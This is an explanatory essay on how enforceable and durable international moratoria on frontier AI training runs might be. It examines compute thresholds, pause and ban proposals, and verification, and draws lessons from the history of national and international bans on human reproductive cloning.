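# Durability of International Moratoria on Frontier AI Training Runs

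## What a moratorium on frontier AI training would stop

A moratorium on frontier AI training is an agreed halt to the computations that produce the most capable AI models. "Frontier" means at or near the highest general capability yet reached, so the bar rises as models improve. Researchers, campaigners and some company leaders have proposed halting or slowing this work since 2023. Most of them want an international agreement, because developers in one country could carry on if those in another stopped. No binding moratorium is in force as of December 2026. Whether one could be enforced and could last depends first on what developers would have to stop doing.

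### How developers build a frontier model

A modern AI model is a neural network, which uses a very large set of numbers called weights to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training software sets the weights by repeatedly running examples through the network, measuring the errors and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce them. This whole computation is called a training run.

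According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, training begins with pretraining, which exposes the network to billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio. Pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but needs more work before it is useful as a product.

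In post-training, developers train the base model further on chosen examples. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. People judge some of the outputs, and software can check answers in mathematics and programming. The expert assessment found that since January 2025 capability gains had come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when in use, rather than from larger models alone. A rule that stopped only new pretraining would therefore leave developers free to keep improving the base models they already have.

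All of this needs a great deal of hardware. In November 2026, the *Trends in AI* dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI listed the largest known data centre as equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip usually used for comparison. The biggest sites draw nearly a gigawatt, roughly as much as a million American homes, and take about two years to build. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the computation for a single frontier run cost about $500 million at the start of 2026 and projects $1–10 billion for the next generation.

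### Why most proposals target large runs

Researchers measure the size of a run in FLOP, or floating-point operations: single additions or multiplications of numbers with a decimal point. The figure is a total, like the distance a car has driven, and not a speed. To estimate it, multiply the number of chips by the operations each performs per second and by the length of the run in seconds. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in a large run. A hundred thousand of them working for 90 days would carry out about

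10⁵ × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Real training runs have reached this size. The largest that Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so companies have probably carried out larger runs since Grok 4's release in July 2025 without publishing the figures.

Training compute appeals to people drafting agreements partly because it predicts capability. Models trained with more compute tend to perform better, a regularity known as scaling laws. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposals, records the objection that this is an observed pattern rather than a law of nature, and treats compute as an "initial filter" for risky models. Unlike testing, this filter can be applied before training starts, because developers already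 know roughly how much compute a run will use.

Compute is also physical. Unlike software, which fits on a portable drive, a hundred thousand chips need a building, a power supply and a seller. Scholefield and colleagues quote an earlier description of compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", meaning that outsiders can find it, suppliers can refuse to sell it and inspectors can count it. The supply chain is also narrow. MIRI, a research nonprofit that wants the development of superhuman AI halted, names the bottlenecks in the *Summary* of its draft US–China agreement: Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan fabricates them, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that TSMC uses.

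Ownership of the chips is less concentrated than their manufacture. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Inspectors who watched only those five companies would probably miss most of the hardware.

### Fixed-term pauses, bans, conditional pauses and pacing

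Proposals differ in what would end the restriction, and this shapes how hard they are to enforce.

A fixed-term pause ends on a set date. The best-known example was proposed in the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. The letter asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 31,000 people signed it. It called for the pause to be "public and verifiable" and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Fortune (2023) pointed out at the time that the letter contained no method of verification. The letter also did not define "more powerful than GPT-4", though a week later the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested a threshold of training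 compute. The FAQs also stressed that other AI research and the use of products already on the market would continue.

The labs did not pause after the letter. Longterm Wiki's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* records that governments grew more concerned while companies accelerated and spent vast sums on infrastructure. GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and MIRI cites an estimate that there were about 30 such models by 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP and projects around 30 by the start of 2027. This suggests that an appeal alone could not overcome the competitive pressure that the institute's own staff thought might keep labs training even if they wanted to stop. It is not evidence that a binding rule would fail, since the letter had no monitoring or penalties.

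A ban has no planned end. The nearest prominent example is a one-sentence statement that the same institute released on 22 October 2025, the day Bloomberg Law published *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement's signatories, now more than 134,000, call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. They would lift it only once scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and once there is "strong public buy-in".

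Signatories disagree about what to call this. One, writing in Asia Times, called it a global ban, in contrast to the temporary pause of 2023. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who considers it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The wording supports either reading. It includes conditions for lifting the prohibition, but no date, no measure of consensus and no body with the authority to declare the conditions met. In practice, such a rule would last until its parties agreed to drop it. The rule would also target a kind of system that nobody has built yet, so governments would need another rule specifying which training runs might lead to one.

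Under a conditional pause, training stops or resumes depending on the result of an assessment. Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty of this type, which would include the United States and China and cover both military and civilian models. States would set a compute threshold, and any developer above it would have to admit auditors. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would examine each model periodically during development, with access to its inner workings. Other auditors would check the developer's security and management. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, the states would have to make sure that development paused.

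The institutes are supposed to be convinced that a model poses no unacceptable risk, yet the pause follows only when they determine that it does pose one. Many models could fall between the two because, as the same proposal acknowledges, current tests cannot certify a system as safe. The treaty would come close to a standing halt if doubt were enough to trigger a pause, and would look more like ordinary product regulation if it were not. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) takes the stricter approach. It wants no training of general systems beyond GPT-4 until their safety can be guaranteed and they are under democratic control, and it accepts that this may never happen.

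Pacing slows development without stopping it. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, one of the leading developers, argues for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wants companies to slow how quickly they improve their models' capabilities, but expects that progress "will still seem fast". Pacing gives up less progress than a halt, but it is harder to police, because inspectors can check whether a large run is under way more easily than they can judge whether capabilities are rising faster than an agreed rate.

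### The arguments for and against

Supporters mainly want time. Amodei favours pacing to give risk prevention a chance to keep up with capability. The 2023 signatories wanted labs and outside experts to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, while policymakers sped up work on new regulators, audits and liability rules. The institute's staff conceded almost at once that this work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", but hoped that a pause would at least build the political will for it. A short pause that ended with the protocols unwritten would have achieved little.

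The other use of the time is to let the public decide. The letter's signatories objected to leaving such choices to "unelected tech leaders", and public consent is one of the two conditions in the 2025 statement. In a US poll that the institute, a campaigning organisation, released with the statement, 64% of respondents wanted superintelligence held back until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an AP-NORC poll from October 2026 in which 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast. Neither result shows that people would accept the drawbacks of a halt. People also want a slower pace for different reasons, including jobs, inequality and the electricity that data centres use, and a moratorium on training would do little about the data centres already running.

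First, a moratorium would forgo some of the benefits of frontier AI. Amodei, whose own father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, favours slowing down but argues that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Many signatories of the 2025 statement reply that specialised tools for medicine or energy can deliver such benefits without superintelligence, but nobody has established that they can. A longer halt would also forgo more of these benefits.

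Opponents also fear handing an advantage to rivals. The institute answered in 2023 that six months is too short for others to catch up, and that nobody wins by building a system they cannot control. The claim about catching up weakens quickly as a pause gets longer. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a rival that kept to the trend while others stood still would be using about 2.2 times as much after six months and 25 times as much after two years. PauseAI accepts this and concludes that a long pause has to be global. josefely likewise argues that slowing down alone does not work. For anyone who accepts this reasoning, the objection counts against unilateral pauses but leaves open a pause that rivals can verify.

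Both supporters and critics of a moratorium worry about concentration of power. Some of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would reserve the largest runs for a single international laboratory, giving it a monopoly on the most capable systems. The treaty they propose has no such exemption. Even without one, a compute limit set below today's frontier would let the current leaders keep models that no newcomer could lawfully match, unless the agreement also restricted those models. Supporters answer that an unrestrained race also concentrates power. PauseAI, for example, considers superintelligence too powerful for any single company or country to control.

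### Four tests of a moratorium

A moratorium is enforceable if its parties can stop one another from breaking it, and lasting if it stays in place as long as its purpose requires. Four tests make these terms precise enough to apply.

The first test is coverage, or whether the rule reaches the dangerous activity. A limit on pretraining fails if reinforcement learning on an existing model can produce the same abilities. A rule that passes when it is signed can also fail later, as developers learn to do more with less compute.

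Next, other parties need to detect the violation, whether it is training in a hidden data centre or undeclared work in a declared one, and their evidence has to be good enough to act on.

The other parties must also be able to respond to a violation in time. A party attempts a breakout when it resumes prohibited development, secretly or openly, to gain a lead. The response window is the time the others have before that lead becomes decisive, and it may be short. If all the chips in the largest known data centre were used for one run at 40% of their peak speed, they could repeat the Grok 4 computation in about ten days. MIRI's draft gives a state five days just to respond to an inquiry about a suspected violation.

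Finally, a moratorium's durability depends on whether the parties continue to want it. Support can weaken as governments change, alarm fades when no disaster follows, and the forgone benefits become easier to see. Inspections cannot prevent a state from withdrawing, which MIRI's draft would allow after 12 months' notice.

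## How human reproductive cloning came to be banned

Governments tried to stop human reproductive cloning, which means creating a child who is a genetic copy of an existing person, before anyone had done it. Dozens have banned it since 1997. Scientists have cloned many other mammals in that time, but nobody has produced a verified cloned child. Diplomats also tried and failed to turn the national bans into a worldwide treaty. People designing a moratorium on AI training can learn from both the lasting national bans and the failed treaty effort.

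### Dolly and the cloning technique

Dolly, a sheep born at the Roslin Institute in Scotland on 5 July 1996, was the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Intense public debate followed her unveiling in February 1997 (University of Edinburgh, *Dolly the sheep continues to inspire 20 years after media storm*, 2017).

The method is called somatic cell nuclear transfer, and The Conversation's *Dolly the sheep and the human cloning debate twenty years later* explains how it involved three sheep. The researchers took an egg from a Scottish Blackface ewe and removed its nucleus, the part of a cell that holds nearly all the DNA. They replaced it with the nucleus of a somatic (ordinary body) cell from the mammary gland of a Finn Dorset ewe. An electrical pulse fused the two and made the egg start dividing, as if a sperm had fertilised it. The researchers then implanted the embryo in a third ewe,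 which carried it to term. Dolly was therefore a nearly exact copy of the Finn Dorset ewe, not of the sheep that gave birth to her. The small fraction of her DNA that lay outside the nucleus came from the egg.

Today in History's *Dolly the Sheep Born* reports one live lamb from 277 attempts, each using an egg with a transferred nucleus. Only 29 of the eggs grew into embryos fit to implant, and the team placed these in 13 ewes. At the same rate, one cloned child would require hundreds of donated eggs and about a dozen surrogate mothers, nearly all of whom would have no baby. Scientists later cloned cows, horses, cats, dogs and pigs, but the Genetic Literacy Project's *20 years after Dolly the sheep, human cloning is no closer* (2017) noted that the process often introduced genetic errors and that many cloned animals died young.

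The same technique is used in research cloning, also called therapeutic cloning, in which scientists make a cloned human embryo and take stem cells from it for study or possible treatments, but never implant it. The laboratory work is identical to that of reproductive cloning up to implantation. This overlap later divided the governments that wanted a ban.

### The first responses, 1997–1998

The US government's first step was to restrict its own spending. Within weeks of the announcement, President Bill Clinton barred federal funding for cloning human beings, though his order did not apply to private money. Federal money was already unavailable for research that created or destroyed human embryos. Clinton also gave the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, a panel of outside experts, 90 days to report.

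The National Bioethics Advisory Commission based its advice on safety. *Legal and Policy Considerations*, a chapter of its report, says that cloning a child would be a premature experiment with unacceptable risks for that child. The commission considered this sufficient reason for a prohibition "at this time", even if a court treated cloning as part of a fundamental right to have children. Its members could not agree on how much weight to give other objections, such as psychological harm to the clone or damage to family relationships and human dignity, and left these for further public discussion. They also found that existing American law would discourage attempts at cloning and make most of them visible to regulators, but would not prohibit all of them.

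They recommended that the government keep the funding ban and immediately ask private firms and clinics to observe it voluntarily. They also recommended that professional societies declare any attempt to clone a child "an irresponsible, unethical, and unprofessional act". Any law Congress passed should, in their view, expire after three to five years and not interfere with other research. *A Rush to Caution* (Epstein 1998) sets out and criticises these recommendations.

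Epstein, a legal scholar, preferred "watchful waiting" to any prohibition. Epstein thought the danger to the child was already proving temporary, while the religious and ethical objections would grow more insistent as the technique improved. A ban that began as a safety measure could then continue on other grounds. The deaths among cloned animals since 1997 do not support the claim that the danger would soon pass. But Epstein identified a real difficulty for any temporary moratorium. Its supporters may agree to start it for one reason, then disagree about ending it because they also have other reasons.

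International bodies also acted within a year. In 1997 UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted the nonbinding *Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights*, which rejected human reproductive cloning. The World Health Organization passed nonbinding resolutions on the subject in 1997 and 1998.

The first binding treaty came from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that has 46 member states and is separate from the European Union. The *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998) opened for signature in Paris on 12 January of that year, less than a year after the news of Dolly. It prohibits any intervention that seeks to create a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. The preamble bases the ban on human dignity rather than safety, because deliberately creating genetically identical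 people treats human beings as instruments, an objection that would still apply if cloning became safe.

Nineteen states signed the protocol on the first day. It needed five ratifications to come into force, and did so on 1 March 2001, after Slovakia, Slovenia, Greece and Spain had ratified it and Georgia had supplied the fifth ratification in November 2000. The Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025) lists 24 ratifications as of November 2025. Another nine states, including France, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden, have signed but not ratified. Germany and the United Kingdom cannot join the protocol because they have not signed the Council's broader convention on biomedicine. The United States, Japan and Canada were also entitled to join the convention but have not.

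These gaps are weak evidence of attitudes to cloning itself, since France, Germany and the United Kingdom all ban it in their own law. The protocol also left room for disagreement about embryos. When the Dutch government signed, it declared that it understood "human being" to mean only a person who has been born. On that reading, the protocol would not ban research cloning.

### The United Nations negotiation, 2001–2005

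By 2001 several people had announced plans to clone a child, including the Raelians, a religious movement, and Severino Antinori, an Italian fertility doctor who would not name the country where the work was under way. Bans in some countries could not stop a doctor who was willing to work in another. *Legal and Ethical Approaches to Stem Cell and Cloning Research* (Isasi, Knoppers and colleagues, 2004) credits these projects, along with Dolly, with prompting governments around the world to act.

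France and Germany therefore asked the UN General Assembly for a treaty against reproductive cloning. According to the Center for Public Integrity, they argued that a treaty would lead member states to pass their own laws and fill the legal vacuum in most of the world. They deliberately limited the proposal to the one practice that nearly everyone opposed and left research cloning to each country.

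The Vatican, which has observer status at the UN, was the first to propose adding research cloning to the ban. The Catholic Church regards embryos as human beings, so it objected to a narrow ban that would forbid scientists to implant a cloned embryo but allow them to create and destroy one. The United States took the same view. *Franco-German Partial-Cloning Ban Faces Broad Opposition at UN*, published by C-Fam, a campaign group that opposes all cloning, quotes a US delegate who called the production of embryos for immediate destruction "an equal affront to human life and dignity". Supporters of a total ban also feared that a treaty against reproductive cloning alone would implicitly approve research cloning.

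Governments that wanted research cloning could not accept a total ban, and scientists backed them. A network of 63 national science academies, many from developing countries, urged the UN to ban reproductive cloning everywhere but allow research cloning, as Lorenzi reported in *Ban reproductive cloning, scientists urge UN*. The Netherlands suggested a five-year moratorium on research cloning as a compromise, but this did not settle the dispute.

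*Variations and voids* (Pattinson and Caulfield, 2004) compared the rules in 30 countries and found that recent measures agreed only in banning reproductive cloning. Seventeen countries did not permit research cloning, and up to thirteen may have permitted it. A treaty limited to the ban both camps supported would have changed little in most of these countries, but neither camp would let the other decide what the treaty implied about research cloning.

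In November 2003 a group of Islamic countries moved to postpone the matter for two years, and the motion passed by 80 votes to 79. Cameron, who had advised the US delegation and wanted a total ban, blamed the delay on opponents who expected to lose. By Cameron's count, 64 countries had agreed to co-sponsor the total ban and about 40 more supported it, which would have been a majority of the UN's members. A majority could have adopted a text, but a treaty binds only the states that ratify it. Britain and other countries with active research programmes would probably have stayed out, and they were among the countries whose scientists had the skills to clone.

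The General Assembly later cut the postponement to one year, but the division remained. Italy then proposed a declaration, which needs no ratification and carries no penalties. McCook reported in *UN bans reproductive cloning* that the Assembly's legal committee approved a modified version by a slim majority in February 2005, and that one diplomat called the text intentionally ambiguous. The full Assembly adopted it on 8 March by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions.

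The declaration calls on states to prohibit all kinds of cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life, but it does not define when life begins. Governments that regard every embryo as a human life can read this as a total ban, while others can read "inasmuch as" as a condition and continue research they consider compatible with dignity. C-Fam's *General Assembly Calls on Nations to Ban All Forms of Human Cloning* reads the declaration as a total ban.

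The vote was a poor measure of support for reproductive cloning because several governments were voting on research and the status of the embryo instead. The United Kingdom voted against the declaration although it had made reproductive cloning a crime four years earlier. Spain and Greece also voted against it, although both had already ratified the European protocol. France and Germany had begun the process together, but Germany voted in favour and France against.

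### UNESCO's attempts at a treaty, 2008–2015

UNESCO reopened the question in 2008, after researchers at the United Nations University published a report on whether human reproductive cloning was inevitable. In *The global governance of human cloning*, Langlois (2017) uses official records and first-hand observation of several meetings to reconstruct what followed. Two committees were involved, one of independent bioethics experts and the other of government representatives.

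A working group of the experts recommended a binding convention in 2008. Many participants expected a repeat of the earlier quarrel, so in 2009 the group recommended further dialogue instead. In 2010 it returned to the idea of a convention or moratorium, arguing that developing countries without cloning laws particularly needed one. Government representatives were unenthusiastic. The American delegation asked why a convention was "back on the table", and Germany and Brazil preferred to leave things as they were. One of the experts asked those two governments why a treaty was premature in 2010 if it had been timely in 2001.

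The experts were also divided in 2011. Some no longer found the ethical case against reproductive cloning convincing, and others saw no point in continuing while governments disagreed. Several members wanted a vote on the working group's statement, but the committee's chair opposed one because the committee had always decided by consensus. UNESCO dropped the matter without formally deciding for or against a convention.

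The chair thought consensus would always be impossible because the real disagreement was about the status of the early embryo. Langlois puts more of the blame on procedure. Strict consensus gave each member a veto, and the committee's public session on cloning in 2011 lasted little more than an hour. Events in 2015 partly support Langlois. The experts again called for a binding ban on reproductive cloning, and this time the government representatives described the recommendations as "pertinent and timely". By then the committee allowed more time for discussion, but scientists had also cloned human embryos, and the United States no longer had a seat among the government representatives. Any of these changes could explain the shift. However, nobody began to draft a treaty, and UNESCO's experts left cloning out of their programme for 2016–2017. There is still no global treaty against human reproductive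 cloning.

### National laws and the gap in the United States

The prohibition exists mainly in national law. In the most recent broad count, Masci (2017), of the Pew Research Center, found that more than 40 countries formally banned human cloning, including the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Japan. That is about a fifth of the UN's 193 members. Greely (2020), in *'A real mystery'*, points out that many countries have never banned reproductive cloning, so Lin (2026), in *Legal, ethical and moral dilemma of human cloning*, overstates the position by describing it as "globally banned or restricted".

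China had no ban at the time of Masci's count but has since adopted one. A new section of its criminal law, in force since 1 March 2021, prohibits implanting cloned or gene-edited human embryos in people or animals. Sixth Tone's *Can China's New Criminal Law Deter the Next He Jiankui?* connects the change to the scientist who produced the first gene-edited babies. Offenders face up to seven years in prison, according to China Daily. The maximum in Slovakia is eight years, according to *The Evolution of Legislation in the Field of Medically Assisted Reproduction*, and the ban there also covers research cloning.

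The British ban shows how quickly a new technique can fall outside an old law. After the news about Dolly, the national fertility regulator announced that cloning required a licence under a 1990 Act and that it would not license cloning for treatment. *Using a moot to develop students' understanding of human cloning* recounts how the Pro-Life Alliance, a pressure group opposed to cloning, then went to court to argue that the Act did not cover embryos made by Dolly's method, and how a judge agreed in November 2001. For a few weeks no British statute clearly prohibited reproductive cloning, until Parliament passed an emergency law that made it a crime. Higher courts later overturned the judgment, but the new law stayed in force.

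The United States has no federal ban for the same reason that the UN has no treaty. The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*, a survey by a journal that favours a total ban, covers the bills introduced since March 1997, when the first one appeared days after the news about Dolly. Republicans generally supported bans on all human cloning, while Democrats generally wanted to ban only the implantation of cloned embryos and allow research. Critics called the Democrats' proposals "clone-and-kill" laws because scientists would eventually have to destroy the embryos they were barred from implanting.

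The House of Representatives passed a total ban on human cloning by 265 votes to 162 in July 2001 and passed it again in 2003, but the Senate never voted on either bill. Senator Sam Brownback, who sponsored the Senate version, needed 60 votes to overcome delaying tactics and probably did not have them. Russo reported in *Cloning steps sideways* that Brownback considered proposing a two-year moratorium instead. In 2007 the House rejected a ban on reproductive cloning alone by 213 votes to 204. By then, most members of Congress had voted for some ban that would have covered reproductive cloning, but none became law.

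The United States has no federal statute banning human reproductive cloning and relies instead on a letter from the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines. In 1998 the agency told the committees that review research at universities and hospitals that anyone who wanted to clone a human being needed its permission, and that it would refuse because of unresolved safety questions. It did nothing further. No court has tested the agency's claim of authority, which rests on safety alone and so would weaken if cloning became safe.

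State laws fill part of the gap. Some time after May 2013, The New Atlantis counted seven states that banned all human cloning and ten that banned only reproductive cloning. More than half of the states had no law on the subject, including Oregon, where in 2013 scientists made the first cloned human embryos to yield stem cells. Some states may have changed their laws since the count.

The earliest state laws also show what can happen when a ban has an expiry date. Sonfield's *Not Waiting for Congress to Act* lists five state bans passed between 1997 and 2001. Michigan and Virginia banned all cloning permanently. California, Louisiana and Rhode Island banned only reproductive cloning, and set their laws to expire in 2003. California and Rhode Island still had bans a decade later. Louisiana, which had threatened offenders with up to ten years in prison and a fine of $10 million, appears on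 neither of The New Atlantis' lists, so its ban had apparently lapsed. Three cases are too few to support a general rule, but they show that a moratorium with an end date depends on legislators to renew it.

### The claims of cloned births

On 27 December 2002 a company called Clonaid, founded by the Raelians, announced that an American woman had given birth to a clone of herself. The company called the baby Eve and promised proof. A genetic test would have been simple, because a clone would share all of the woman's nuclear DNA rather than the half that an ordinary child inherits. Michael Guillen, a former television science editor, agreed to have independent scientists do the test. He suspended the effort in January 2003 because Clonaid had not given the scientists access to the family, and warned that the announcement might be a hoax. Clonaid claimed several more births but never produced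 a child or a sample for testing.

Antinori said in 2002 that a patient was pregnant with a clone, but never presented a baby. Panayiotis Zavos, a fertility specialist in the United States and a former partner of Antinori, announced in January 2004 that he had implanted a cloned embryo in a woman, but later said she had not become pregnant.

There were also good technical reasons for doubt. Scientists had no solid proof that anyone could clone a human embryo until 2013, a decade after Clonaid's announcement. Even specialists had only limited success cloning monkeys, which are a closer guide to the human case than sheep. In 2010, the Oregon laboratory that later cloned human embryos reported that a cloned monkey pregnancy had ended in miscarriage after 81 days. Hwang Woo Suk's widely celebrated work on cloned human embryos turned out to be fraudulent, even though it came from a respected laboratory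 in South Korea.

Greely noted in 2020 that nobody had announced a new attempt to clone a baby since the 2013 proof, and Lin found no scientific evidence of a cloned birth as of September 2026. Neither finding rules out a secret attempt. The European protocol leaves enforcement to national authorities, and no international body has authority to inspect fertility clinics for cloning, so it could fall to a journalist to check Clonaid's claim. The restriction has lasted almost thirty years without a global treaty.

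## Why the cloning bans have held, and which reasons apply to AI

Nobody has produced a verified cloned child in almost thirty years, but the bans may not be the reason. Five explanations are plausible: cloning is dangerous and usually fails, few people want a cloned child, scientists condemn the attempt, many countries punish it, and a violation would produce a visible child and give a state little advantage. Cloning is a useful precedent for AI only if the conditions that prevented it also apply to training runs, or if governments could create them.

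### A technique that usually fails

For about twenty years after Dolly, nobody could clone a monkey by the same method, so there was little reason to expect it to work in people. Scientific American's *Monkey Cloning Failures Cast Doubt on Feasibility of Human Reproductive Cloning* describes an early study of 716 cloned monkey embryos at the University of Pittsburgh. The researchers placed 33 in surrogate mothers, and none led to a successful pregnancy. The embryos lacked two proteins that help dividing cells split their chromosomes evenly, so some cells had too many and others too few.

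In the 2013 breakthrough in human cloning, Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon produced embryonic stem cells, which can become almost any tissue, but no pregnancy. According to Scientific American's *Patient-Specific Human Embryonic Stem Cells Created by Cloning*, the team first tested its methods on more than 1,000 monkey eggs. It then needed only 15 human eggs from one donor to make one stem cell line and 5 from another donor to make a second. But this efficiency did not extend to pregnancy. Mitalipov had been trying to produce a cloned monkey for more than a decade without success.

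In January 2018, a team in Shanghai announced the birth of two cloned long-tailed macaques. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Meet Zhong Zhong and Hua Hua, the First Monkey Clones* (2018) attributes the result mainly to substances that corrected gene activity in the embryo after nuclear transfer. Both monkeys were cloned from the cells of a fetus, and clones made from adult cells lived only a few hours. A year later, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2019) reported five clones of a young adult in *Cloning of a gene-edited macaque monkey by somatic cell nuclear transfer*, all alive at between 51 and 141 days old.

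Rhesus monkeys were harder to clone. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application*, found that the standard method produced abnormal placentas. They therefore moved the inner cells of each cloned embryo, which form the body, into the outer shell of an ordinary fertilised embryo, which forms most of the placenta. This produced one healthy male, which was still alive more than two years later. In the table, the figures for the 2018 births come from CGTN's *Chinese scientists clone monkeys in world first*, and the others come from the two papers.

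| Monkeys and method | Embryos transferred | Surrogates | Live births |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-tailed macaques, fetal cells (2018) | 79 | 21 | 2 |
| Long-tailed macaques, young adult's cells (2019) | 325 | 65 | 5 |
| Rhesus monkeys, standard method (2024) | 484 | 96 | 1, which died within a day |
| Rhesus monkeys, replacement placenta cells (2024) | 11 | 7 | 1 |

The standard method took 888 embryos and 182 surrogates to produce eight live births. The replacement method looks far better, but the evidence is a single birth, and the researchers needed 113 cloned embryos to obtain the 11 they transferred. Progress in other mammals has also been slow. Samiec (2024), in *Molecular Mechanisms of Somatic Cell Cloning and Other Assisted Reproductive Technologies*, counts 25 cloned species and puts the success rate at 0.1% to 5% of the eggs used.

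The scientists behind a cloned foal born in September 2026, however, say that cloning humans "would not be complicated" and that the only limitation is ethical (Castro, 2026, *The researchers who achieved Chile's first cloned horse*). Their experience is with livestock, and a cow they cloned in 2008 died at three months. The monkey results suggest that a determined group might now obtain a live human birth, but only after many miscarriages and probably some dead infants. The failure rate no longer makes human cloning impossible, but it remains a strong reason not to try.

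### Little demand for cloned children

In 1997 the National Bioethics Advisory Commission expected few people to have a strong interest in cloning a child. It also warned, citing the history of in vitro fertilisation, that professionals will try to supply any new fertility service that has enough well-funded customers. One biologist estimated at the time that at least ten American fertility clinics had the necessary technology. There is no record that any of them used it. This is consistent with weak demand, but later failures to clone monkeys suggest that the clinics would not have succeeded even if they had tried.

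Animal cloning has found buyers who value an exact genetic copy. Breeders pay for copies of outstanding livestock, and the foal in Chile is a copy of a polo pony. Scientific American's *20 Years after Dolly the Sheep Led the Way* reports that one South Korean scientist charged $100,000 to clone a pet, although it was unclear how many owners wanted this. The public also tolerates many failed pregnancies in animal cloning, so its growth does not show whether human cloning lacks customers or that public tolerance.

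Demand for research cloning fell because scientists found a substitute. Since 2006 they have been able to turn adult cells directly into induced pluripotent stem cells, which have most of the uses of embryonic ones and require no eggs or embryos. Scientific American quotes one stem-cell researcher who was surprised in 2013 that anyone was still cloning human embryos. Greely also thinks the substitute cast doubt on the value of research cloning. It also left fewer laboratories with a reason to practise the steps that come before reproductive cloning, though some continued. *Cryopreserved Human Oocytes and Cord Blood Cells* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports obtaining stem cells by cloning with frozen human eggs. Supporters of a prohibition on superintelligence hope that specialised AI tools will reduce demand for superintelligence in the same way. The cloning case suggests that this could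 work if the tools meet most of the same needs.

Demand for human cloning could still arise for another purpose. R3 Bio, a Californian startup, has raised money to grow monkey "organ sacks" that feel nothing, as an alternative to animal testing. According to the Center for Genetics and Society, MIT Technology Review reported that the company's founder also pitched "brainless clones" as backup human bodies. The company denies this, calling allegations of any intent to create human clones "categorically false" in a statement quoted by Silicon Canals. If the report is right, the motive was longer life, and a lack of interest in cloned children would not restrain it.

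### Condemnation by scientists

Leading cloners, including Wilmut, who had led the work on Dolly, opposed human cloning early and publicly. When two fertility specialists announced plans to clone babies, Jaenisch and Wilmut (2001) wrote in *Don't Clone Humans!* that they would never favour copying a person, but their immediate objection was that the plan ignored problems already seen in cloned animals. Most of the 32 scientific and professional societies that the National Bioethics Advisory Commission consulted also thought it wrong to attempt human cloning at that time.

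The sanctions behind this consensus were weak. The commission noted that membership of professional societies is voluntary and that state licensing boards did not pursue violations as vigorously as they could. Malpractice suits were also unlikely to deter cloning, because the patients who could sue would be those who had asked for a clone. The infertility societies, whose members were best able to offer cloning, had not joined the American Medical Association in declaring it unacceptable.

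Condemnation did not stop the Raelians, Antinori or Zavos from announcing attempts to clone humans, but it may have deprived them of skilled help, because the scientists with the best record in animal cloning opposed them. Mitalipov, who came closest to having the necessary skills, said in *Researchers successfully convert human skin cells into embryonic stem cells* (2013), a university press release, that human cloning was "not our focus".

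The restraint also outlasted the public alarm. The New Atlantis' *The Threat of Human Cloning* (2015) contrasts the hearings, presidential order and hundreds of opinion pieces that followed Dolly with the near silence from politicians and commentators after Mitalipov's result, which was much closer to human cloning. Even so, no known attempt to clone a human followed. A restriction can therefore survive a loss of public attention, at least when nobody with money and influence is working to remove it.

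### Places without a law

Criminal penalties are probably not the main reason the cloning bans have held, because there is no sign that anyone tried to clone a child in Oregon or China while neither place had such penalties. When Mitalipov's team made cloned human embryos in Oregon, there was no state or federal statute on cloning. China had the first laboratory able to clone monkeys, but it did not make implanting a cloned human embryo a crime until three years after the laboratory's team announced its success.

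Both were under some official control. The US Food and Drug Administration had said it would refuse permission, and the Shanghai team depended on government grants that officials could have withdrawn. But these cases show that a specific criminal ban was not necessary. Antinori's secrecy about the location suggests that people who did want to clone may still have taken the law seriously.

Rules about earlier stages of the research had a clearer effect. Mitalipov obtained stem cells from cloned monkey embryos in 2007. He told Scientific American that he spent most of the six years before the human result navigating US regulations on embryo research. The experiments took a few months. Limits on federal funding also forced him to maintain a separate laboratory for federally funded projects. These rules governed embryo research, but they slowed the development of skills that anyone cloning a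 child would need.

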